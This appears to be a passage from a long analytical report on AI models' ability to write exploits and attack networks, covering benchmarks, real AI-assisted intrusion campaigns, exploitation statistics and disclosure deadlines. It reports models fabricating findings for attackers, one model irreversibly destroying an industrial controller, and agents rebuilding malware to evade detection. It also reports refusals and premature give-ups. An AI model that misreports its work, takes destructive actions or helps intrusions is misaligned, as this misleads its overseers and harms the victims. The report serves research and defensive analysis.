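| Reached or located memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

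Reaching the faulty code was easy because the fix shows where it is. The three public models in the table could often trigger the flaw and sometimes control a little memory, but V8's sandbox then stopped them almost every time. None of the eight public models in the study ran its own code in this set-up, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it used Codex instead of the researchers' program for running agents.

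More turns would probably not have helped the public models much, because many of their failed runs stopped well before the 300-turn limit. Lee and Brumley conclude that the models' reasoning was the obstacle. Mythos Preview succeeded within the same limit, and carried out one plan that Lee had once discussed with another exploit writer and dismissed as too complex.

CyberBinGym supports this explanation. At least one agent exploited each of 22 tasks, so all 22 were possible. Of these, Codex got no further than a crash on two, Claude on 13 and Kimi on 17. Successful agents worked out what the damaged memory would affect later, after the program had released and reused it. They also dropped ideas that their own tests contradicted. On one task, Kimi kept studying code that no ordinary input could reach, while Codex found another flaw and exploited it. Longer reasoning also helped, as Codex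 exploited five of 20 tasks at the maximum reasoning setting and none with reasoning switched off.

The flaw itself may also limit what an attacker can do. Codex triggered all ten CyberBinGym flaws in which a program releases memory incorrectly, but exploited only one. It exploited eight of the 15 flaws in which a program follows an invalid memory address.

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, where triggering a flaw is enough, but 25.95% on ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, several benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were already close to their maximum scores, and the difference between the two models became visible only with ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

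### Why the same model gets different scores

GPT-5.5's score of 25.95% (233 of 898 tasks) is almost double the 13.4% (120 tasks) that Wang and colleagues measured on the same benchmark in the original paper. A model's score depends heavily on how the test is run, and OpenAI may have allowed more time, used different tools or counted exploits of other flaws.

Mythos Preview's results on V8 differ even more. With mitigations on, it exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench gave it the fix and three runs per flaw. The flaws in ExploitBench were probably also more likely to be exploitable, since they come from a collection that tracks V8 exploits. ExploitGym includes many crashes found by fuzzers, some of which may be impossible to exploit, so the 17.5% is an average over a mixed collection.

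CyberBinGym's tasks are not typical either. Wijayadi and colleagues chose 100 of 604 usable cases, deliberately including more of the complex programs and rare types of flaw. Codex did slightly better on the complex programs, perhaps because a larger program gives an attacker more to work with. Neither benchmark covers phones or Windows.

The time limit holds some models back more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, even when Wang and colleagues allowed it six hours per task. Mythos Preview was still exploiting more flaws well past two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. Including these longer runs, 239 of the 898 flaws (27%) were exploited by at least one of the tested models.

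An attacker can also retry, and needs only one working exploit. Many attackers could afford to do this. GPT-5.5's attempts in ExploitGym cost $34.55 each on average, including failures, or about $260 for each flaw it exploited. The same calculation gives about $140 for Codex in CyberBinGym. In 2024, Fang and colleagues put the cost at $8.80 for their easier set.

Wang and colleagues switched off the safety filters that normally block such requests, to measure what the models can do. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the agent made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used a single tool. However, the instructions in that trial made no attempt to get round the filters. Some models also refused tasks without being blocked by a filter, including GPT-5.4, which refused 36. Others stopped early. Claude Opus 4.7 often concluded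 that a flaw could not be exploited, which helps explain why it solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6.

Staff from the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among ExploitGym's authors, although the academic authors designed the benchmark. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself for both ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues say that all models in ExploitGym had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Only one AI judge, a Claude model, checked Mythos Preview's successes, while two judges checked those of most other models. When compared with human experts, the Claude judge was right in 56 of 58 cases, and both of its errors credited an exploit of the wrong flaw. Mythos Preview's total may therefore be a little high, but hardly by enough to change the overall findings.

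### Newer models

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives these scores, with production safeguards off for Astra:

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

GPT-5.5 scored very differently when OpenAI tested it, so part of the rise from 17.5% to 42.4% may come from the test set-up. Astra's lead over Sol is stronger evidence of progress because OpenAI tested both.

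An ExploitBench percentage can be the average share of steps a model completed or the share of flaws it exploited. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.90 of 16 steps, or 62%, in runs with occasional hints. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%. Astra scored 100%, which means it exploited all 41 flaws under either measure.

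OpenAI itself doubted that result because the flaws are public, and a model may have seen exploits for them in its training data. Lee and Brumley had tried to prevent simple copying by changing memory addresses between checks, and they gave no credit to the 429 submissions they caught relying on fixed addresses. A model could still remember the general method.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra ran its own code 39.0% of the time, and Sol did so 5.5% of the time. The fall from 100% suggests that memory helped on the older flaws, but the new ones may just be harder. The 39% is still a large advance, because in May no public model had run its own code on any of the older V8 flaws in Lee and Brumley's main trial. Astra also found two zero-days during the new test and used them in an exploit.

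The version of Astra that OpenAI released refuses to write exploits, even as proof that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders fuller access.

OpenAI says that in separate tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that took control outside the browser's sandbox when someone opened a web page. That goes further than ExploitBench, where full success means control of roughly one browser tab. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, describes trials on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved substantially on challenges rated easy, medium and hard, but solved none in the top category, "Elite".

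## What more does an attack on a real system require?

An attacker who has a reliable exploit for the picture library must still find a photo site they can reach and adapt the exploit to it. Getting from the site's thumbnail process to its customers' albums often takes passwords or permissions that belong to someone else. The attacker must also recognise which server holds the albums, check that the copied files are what they seem, and do all this before the owner notices and shuts them out.

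Some attackers get in without an exploit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Several got in by phishing (tricking people into handing over access) or with stolen passwords and keys. One attacker started with an access token stolen from a developer and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic considers AI-written exploits dangerous, but sees a greater risk in the speed and reach that AI gives attackers at every stage.

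*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute (2026), reports that AI agents struggle to link separate tasks into a long operation and often stop after one objective. In large networks, minor faults distract them from critical flaws nearby. Agents also tend to need several tries, and on a monitored network a failed try can alert the defenders. Military attackers must also make judgements that no benchmark tests, such as whether an operation is worth the risk that the victim will identify who did it. The paper's evidence on long operations came from older models, and tests on simulated networks in 2026 show that newer ones do considerably better.

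### The UK institute's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure how well AI agents carry out sustained attacks. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

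In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts in May, and that GPT-5.5 finished three. The Decoder had earlier reported that GPT-5.5 finished two.

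With only ten attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between three and six. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment, gives firmer evidence that the later version was better. The April version never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, while the May version finished it in three of ten attempts.

By July the most capable American models were getting further still, reaching step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, according to TechInformed. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other people can run it on their own computers without Moonshot monitoring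 their use.

These attempts are cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Most models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so they would probably have got further with a higher limit.

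The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network. Nobody monitors it, it has no defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. As of 25 November, no post title on AISI's blog mentioned results from such a range.

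### What changes when someone defends the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers with and without defenders on commercial training networks, a set of eight smaller test networks and ranges built to military standards. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time, depending on the network. When other AI agents defended the networks, the attackers' success rate fell to 0–55%.

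The defending model did not have to be the strongest available. In one business scenario, a smaller model that an organisation could run on its own hardware detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a leading model took about two hours. The quality of monitoring mattered most. Every successful move from one computer to another depended on login credentials, so a defender who can see account activity has a good chance of noticing an intruder. But an attacker that succeeds up to 55% of the time is still a serious threat, and the AI defenders made some of the same security mistakes as human teams.

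### AgentCyberRange and the value of hints

AISI's range starts after the break-in and follows a largely fixed sequence. In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in China published *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a test that also covers the break-in and leaves the agent to work out where to go. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, 18 of which had been zero-days, and eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. Of these computers, 113 are decoys that don't help an attacker, because most computers on a real network don't either.

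Each task comes at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the agent learns about a website | What the agent learns about a network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its address | The address of an entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also what type of flaw each page has | Also specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or places where passwords have leaked |

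GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, did best of the six systems tested. Given only the addresses, it solved 16.1% of the website tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks in an average run. More hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. On websites, telling agents which pages had flaws helped most, raising the share of tasks solved by up to 21.8 percentage points for one agent. Telling them the type of flaw made a smaller and less consistent difference. Agents often never reached the faulty page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of flaws two actions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six actions away.

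On the networks, several agents gained little from a map alone. They still had to match the map to actual computers, get from one section into another and carry out several steps in the right order. Telling the agents about specific weaknesses helped more, but the best agent still failed more than half of the tasks with this information. Knowing about a flaw is therefore only part of what an attacker needs, even for an agent that is good at writing exploits.

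Liu and colleagues examined why attempts failed. Agents spent much of their effort on computers with nothing to exploit. An experienced tester would have looked at the services and accounts on each computer to judge which ones were worth attacking. In one network, agents needed passwords stored on the company's internal wiki to go further. They took over the wiki but did not search it properly, so they never reached the systems behind it. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed the same tasks.

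Success also varied from run to run. GPT-5.5 once failed to break into a service using a standard tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took over the computer. It solved 31.7% of the network tasks on average and 43.9% at least once in three tries, though an attacker on a live network may not get three tries.

Some of the networks had defences, which agents handled unevenly. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, an agent could alter the file and soon regain access. However, agents also repeatedly attacked honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs, which would have given a watchful defender plenty of signs of an attack.

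GPT-5.5 solved under a third of the network tasks here, although it finished AISI's whole range in three of ten attempts. The decoys explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also stopped each network attempt after 500 steps or two hours, and they say longer runs or better tools might raise the scores. The test does not include phishing, attacks on cloud accounts or the Windows systems that many companies use to control staff access. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the figures probably understate what the best agents can do now.

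### Who did what in the GTG-1002 campaign

The fullest public account of AI in a real attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

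Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with ordinary open-source security tools. People made the main decisions:

| Part of the campaign | Claude's work | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Surveying targets | Listing systems and looking for weaknesses | Whether to move on to an attack |
| Breaking in | Writing and testing exploits | Whether to use them |
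| Moving through the network | Collecting credentials and finding out what each one opened | Whether to use the credentials, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searching databases and sorting the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documenting the whole operation | Apparently, whether to pass access on to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People did little of the work, but they chose the victims and decided how far to go. Dotterrer and colleagues call the campaign "fully automated", which overstates the automation Anthropic described.

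Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* says this checking slowed the campaign and remains one of the practical barriers to attacks without human involvement. Unlike an agent in an exploit benchmark, a real intruder has no automatic check on whether a stolen document is valuable or a password opens anything important.

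Anthropic's account warrants caution. The company did not name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Critics objected that without these indicators, outsiders could not check the account or protect themselves. The 80–90% estimate rests on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Anthropic could not see work that the attackers did elsewhere, so people may have done more than it estimates. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders need AI models such as Claude. Irregular's article interprets Anthropic's findings and provides no independent evidence for them.

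Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more to check, including technical indicators for a Russian espionage operation. Microsoft had already described one of that group's methods in July. Anthropic says the approach it saw in GTG-1002 has since spread to criminals and individual hackers, with people still setting the targets and reviewing what the AI steals. The report makes the 2025 account more plausible but does not confirm its details.

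The Russian group also used AI to avoid detection. Its agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software. If they did, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until it was no longer recognised. Anthropic warns that attackers could in theory do this faster than defenders can update their products. None of the attacks in the September report used Anthropic's strongest class of model, so attackers with access to one might do better.

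### An exploit that destroyed its target

A 2026 test by the security company Forescout shows why controlling a program is not enough to control what happens next. The researchers had an exploit for one model of industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery, and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They had the new controller and a copy of its compiled software, but no source code and no way to see what was happening inside the device while it ran.

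Claude crashed the controller fairly early. Getting the controller to run code the researchers had chosen was much harder, and Claude followed several false leads. The researchers switched to a stronger model, directed it to the faulty part of the software and helped it interpret the surrounding code. The final stage took eight and a half hours of Claude's time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI.

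Once the exploit worked, Claude went from test code that did nothing to two versions that made the controller send a message over the network, all within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to extend the exploit so that they could operate the controller remotely. While Claude was testing more complex versions, one of them wrote to part of the controller's permanent storage, and the device never worked again.

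Claude was following instructions, and the exploit had succeeded. But an exploit only lets someone run code on a device. Predicting what that code will do also requires knowing how the rest of the device works, which Claude was still learning by trial and error. Unlike the targets in exploit benchmarks, the controller could not be reset after a failed attempt.

This was one test on one device, using models Anthropic has since improved on. A person working without AI might have made the same mistake. A more capable agent would probably make fewer such errors, especially if it could observe the device's memory. But it would still be uncertain about a live system whose owner has changed the settings or connected other equipment.

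A controller that fails during an attack may stop a pump or a production line. A spy who caused such a failure would draw attention to the intrusion, and a tester hired by the owner would have broken equipment they were supposed to protect. Forescout considers accidents by hired testers the more immediate danger, and recommends limits on what an agent may do to physical systems even when it has permission to work on them.

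## How often are AI-found flaws attacked, and how soon?

By mid-2026, attackers were known to have exploited about one in 76 of the published flaws credited to AI, according to VulnCheck, the company that audited Anthropic's ledger. That is close to the usual share for software flaws in general. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted all flaws, regardless of how they were found, and reported a much lower share. Both counts end before the autumn of 2026, when Google found an attacker using AI to turn newly fixed flaws into attacks.

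### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses the company's own catalogue of exploited flaws, which includes many that CISA's does not. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity identified the AI-found ones by combining his list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws (1.3%) on the combined list, in products that include Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and Ghost. VulnCheck saw attackers use four of the 14 against its canaries, vulnerable machines it monitors for attacks.

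VulnCheck compares this 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of AI-found flaws that were exploited. To get the 1.4%, VulnCheck took the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 and divided them by the number of CVEs published in those six months, which must have been about 35,000. Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year.

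A fairer test would compare the AI-found flaws with others of the same age, but VulnCheck's figures allow only a rough comparison. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200, or roughly 0.6%, within 31 days. The rate for AI-found flaws was higher, at 14 of 1,061, or about 1.3%. They might therefore attract more attacks than others of their age, but some had probably been public for longer than a month. The sample is also small, and 14 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

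VulnCheck looked separately at Project Glasswing. Of Claude's 23,019 candidate findings up to May, 126 had led to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. The useful rate is one in 126, or 0.8%, which is again unremarkable. The other findings are almost no guide to attackers' interest, since most were unconfirmed, unreported or still under embargo, and an attacker could not have looked them up.

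### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which flaws are found and exploited. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. But it had seen attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

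Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, and zero-days among them from eight to 11. By subtraction, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to seven, which accounts for most of the growth. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements because that is easier than finding new flaws.

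Much of the rise in zero-days comes from August, when Google counted 22. Without that month, the 2026 average would be about nine a month. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that a supplier's release schedule or a single burst of attacks can easily shift such small monthly numbers.

The flaws that Google identified as probably AI-found were more serious than the rest. Half of them allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on a machine from elsewhere on a network, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of them as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. It attributes much of the difference to the people running the searches, who point AI agents at important infrastructure and at code that guards sensitive permissions. A human researcher with the same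 targets might find equally serious flaws. Google calls the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and does not claim a trend.

### Why 1.3% and 0.23% differ

Google's figure covers all flaws, and VulnCheck's figure for all flaws is 1.4%, so dividing one percentage by the other doesn't show that attackers are almost six times as likely to use an AI-found flaw.

| | VulnCheck, AI-found flaws | VulnCheck, all flaws | Google, all flaws |
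|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws considered | 1,061 credited to AI | About 35,000 CVEs published January–June 2026 | About 61,000 CVEs disclosed January–August 2026 |
| Known to be exploited | 14 | 495, including older flaws | 141 |
| Share | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.23% |

The totals of 35,000 and 61,000 are calculated from the published shares, assuming Google's 0.23% includes all 141 exploited flaws. If some of those flaws date from before 2026, the share for 2026 flaws would be lower than 0.23%.

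Most of the gap between 1.4% and 0.23% comes from the catalogues' different counts of exploited flaws. VulnCheck recorded about 83 newly exploited flaws a month and Google about 18. VulnCheck accepts evidence from many sources, 79 of which were the first to report at least one of its 495 cases. Patchstack, which assigns CVE IDs to flaws in WordPress plugins, was first most often. A third of the 495 were in WordPress and other systems for managing websites. Google may apply a stricter standard. For its count of zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group combined its own research with public reports it considered reliable.

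VulnCheck also includes flaws of any age. Only 47.7% of the 884 it added in 2025 had CVE IDs from that year, according to a VulnCheck announcement. The rest of the gap is because Google's period had more new CVEs, about 7,600 a month compared with 5,900.

That number is a poor measure of danger. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports Google's example of the Linux kernel, which received about 5,000 CVE IDs in the period but had no exploited zero-days that Google knew of. Automated procedures for assigning IDs can raise the total and lower the exploited share, even if attacks don't decline. VulnCheck's exploitation rate for all flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, while the number of exploited flaws grew.

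### What the counts miss

Attackers have had little time to exploit recent flaws. More than a third of the flaws in Google's 2026 total became public in July or August, so Google could watch them for two months at most. Attackers often take longer. In VulnCheck's catalogue, 304 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a month before the first known attack. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found that 46% of the flaws on its list of actively exploited flaws in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. The exploited share of the 2026 flaws will therefore almost certainly rise, though nobody yet knows by how much.

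Someone also has to notice the attack. If an intruder used the picture library's flaw against the hospital archive, no canary on the public internet would record it, and the hospital might never learn how the intruder got in. Even when someone does see an attack, a catalogue may not list the flaw. VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA's catalogue contained only 12 of those 61.

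The counts leave out some dangerous exploits because defenders act before attackers can use them. In May, Google described a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. Each flaw also counts only once, whether attackers use it against one organisation or hundreds.

Analysts also cannot fill the gaps by counting published exploits. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE IDs, but much of the increase over the previous year was AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Hundreds of broken exploits also appeared after the PHP patches of October 2026.

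The records are even weaker on who found a flaw. CVE records have no standard field for AI, so analysts depend on finders to mention it. Cloud companies also often repair AI-found flaws in their own services without asking for a CVE ID. Google says that, for these two reasons, public data significantly undercounts AI-found flaws. Attackers who find flaws with AI have no reason to say so either. Counting the missing flaws could lower or raise the 1.3% rate, since attackers never used the ones that cloud companies quietly repaired but did use the ones they found themselves.

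### Whether attacks are coming sooner

VulnCheck reports that, for exploited flaws, the median time from CVE publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of these flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

The full spread of delays explains how both can be true. VulnCheck prints the 2026 figures beside a second, unlabelled set that adds up to 884, its total for 2025, so these are almost certainly the 2025 figures:

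| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The first two rows total 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the proportion of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month hardly changed. The median fell mainly because a smaller proportion had been public for more than a year. That could happen without attackers working faster, because there were 45% more new CVEs than in the previous six months, which gave them more recent flaws to choose from. The rise from 9% to 15% in the second row is consistent with attackers exploiting n-days faster, although the 2026 figure covers only half a year.

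These delays also describe only the flaws that attackers eventually used. The median delay was 80 days, but attackers exploited more than a third of those flaws within the first month, so defenders can't count on having 80 days to install a fix.

The clearest case of a quick attack on an AI-found flaw is CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust's Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access products. An AI research agent from Hacktron found the flaw, which let someone without an account run commands on the machine. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers gained higher privileges, stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

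In that case AI helped the people who reported the flaw. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes an August campaign in which the attacker probably used AI to build and test exploits and to draw up a list of targets. The campaign began four days after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages printers, and hit hundreds of organisations. A count of AI-found flaws would include these two only if AI had discovered them. VulnCheck's 1.3% therefore does not measure how much AI helps attackers, who can use it on flaws that people found.

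Four days is quick by older standards. Anthropic notes that the 2017 WannaCry outbreak came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used, and that 16 of 25 n-days in a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. But BeyondTrust and PaperCut are prominent cases and may not be typical, and attackers sometimes moved this fast before AI could help them.

### The framework Google found in November

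In September 2026, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* said attackers now use AI frameworks (sets of programs built around language models) to follow software updates, work out what each one fixed and build an attack, all without human involvement.

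Google's main evidence is one such framework, which it found alongside data stolen from victims on a server the operator had left exposed. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say who the operator was or how many organisations the operator had attacked. Google also did not establish that an exploit from the framework led to any of the thefts. The find shows that someone built a system to do this work unattended and aimed it at real targets, but not how often the system succeeds.

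CyberBinGym's low exploitation rates are a poor guide here because the framework targeted popular web applications, which are often easier to exploit. An attacker who can try thousands of websites can also profit from a low success rate.

Google's post advertises its own AI defence products, so the company gains from alarm about autonomous attacks. But its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of the November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The AI attack tools Google has seen so far leave plenty of traces that defenders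 can use to detect them.

### Are defenders ahead?

VulnCheck argues that, for now, access to leading models is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, and that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm. Its best evidence is that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, even though suppliers and researchers were publishing far more flaws.

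Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam drew a similar conclusion from the small rise in zero-days that Google reported. He told ITPro that either AI cannot yet find important zero-days on a large scale, or attackers are finding them and keeping them hidden. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws.

There are good reasons to suspect that the counts lag behind the threat. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers still have no known patch, and Anthropic says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Attackers with a capable model may therefore find some of the same flaws before maintainers fix them. Google's figures for n-days also nearly tripled, in contrast to VulnCheck's. AI would help attackers with n-days first, since a published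 fix means they don't have to search for the flaw. VulnCheck's data stops in June, which may explain part of the disagreement.

VulnCheck is right that the surge in AI-found flaws had not brought a matching surge in attacks by the middle of 2026. This does not show that defenders are ahead, because that depends on whether fixes reach users before attackers do, and neither catalogue records when users installed a fix. A better test would follow the 1,061 AI-found flaws for a year or more, along with similar flaws that people found in the same products, and check how many users had installed each fix by the time of the first attack.

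## How do disclosure rules try to get the fix out before the attack?

In coordinated disclosure, the people who find a flaw keep it secret while the software's maintainers repair it. Many finders set a deadline after which they publish the details, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. In November 2026, Google Project Zero and Anthropic both announced much shorter deadlines because they expect other people, including attackers, to find the same flaws sooner than before.

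### From private report to public details

Suppose a researcher has confirmed the picture library's flaw. She privately tells the maintainers which versions it affects and how to reproduce it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also requires a security engineer to review every report from an automated system before OpenAI sends it.

The maintainers check the report, write a fix and test it. Other suppliers ship the library inside their own products, so the maintainers may tell some of them under embargo. They can then all release the fix on the same day, and users install it. The researcher usually publishes the full technical details last. Defenders use those details to test the fix, write detection rules and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

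Each extra recipient of a vulnerability report makes a leak more likely. Google Project Zero asks suppliers not to share its reports unnecessarily, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. But suppliers left out of the embargo learn of the flaw no earlier than attackers do.

Keeping a flaw secret gives the software's maintainers time to fix it, but they have little reason to hurry if nobody else will ever hear of it. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting suppliers choose the publication date. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. Under Project Zero's 90-day deadline, suppliers fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, counting short extensions. One supplier responded 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. These are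 Project Zero's own figures, and some suppliers might have sped up anyway, but the contrast with the earlier decade is large.

Project Zero also publishes when a supplier refuses to fix a flaw, treating the report as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. A supplier that dismisses a report therefore has to be ready to defend that judgement in public, and Project Zero says suppliers have assessed its reports more carefully as a result.

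### Project Zero's route to "Full X"

In a 2020 trial, Project Zero published every flaw on day 90, even if the fix had come out only the day before. Willis (2021), writing for the team, says the aim was to get suppliers to fix flaws earlier, so that users had more time to update. The team saw no significant change, and suppliers kept objecting that flaws were published before most users had installed the fix.

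In 2021 the team switched to "90 + 30". A supplier had 90 days to release a fix, and if it met that deadline, the details stayed private for 30 more days while users updated. A supplier that was nearly ready could ask for 14 extra days. Willis thought the periods could fall to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they stayed at 90 and 30 until November 2026.

In 2025 Project Zero began publishing an early notice within about a week of reporting each flaw. The notice lists the supplier, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Project Zero wanted to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the time between one supplier having a fix and others putting it into their products. For example, a chip maker may have repaired a driver while phones that use the chip still run the old version. Phone makers who see the notice know to ask for the fix.

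Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaced "90 + 30" and the grace period with a single rule called "Full X": Project Zero publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, fixed or not. X is 90 at first, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows when the details come out under each version, counting from the day of the report and ignoring extensions:

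| Supplier releases the fix on | 90 + 30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
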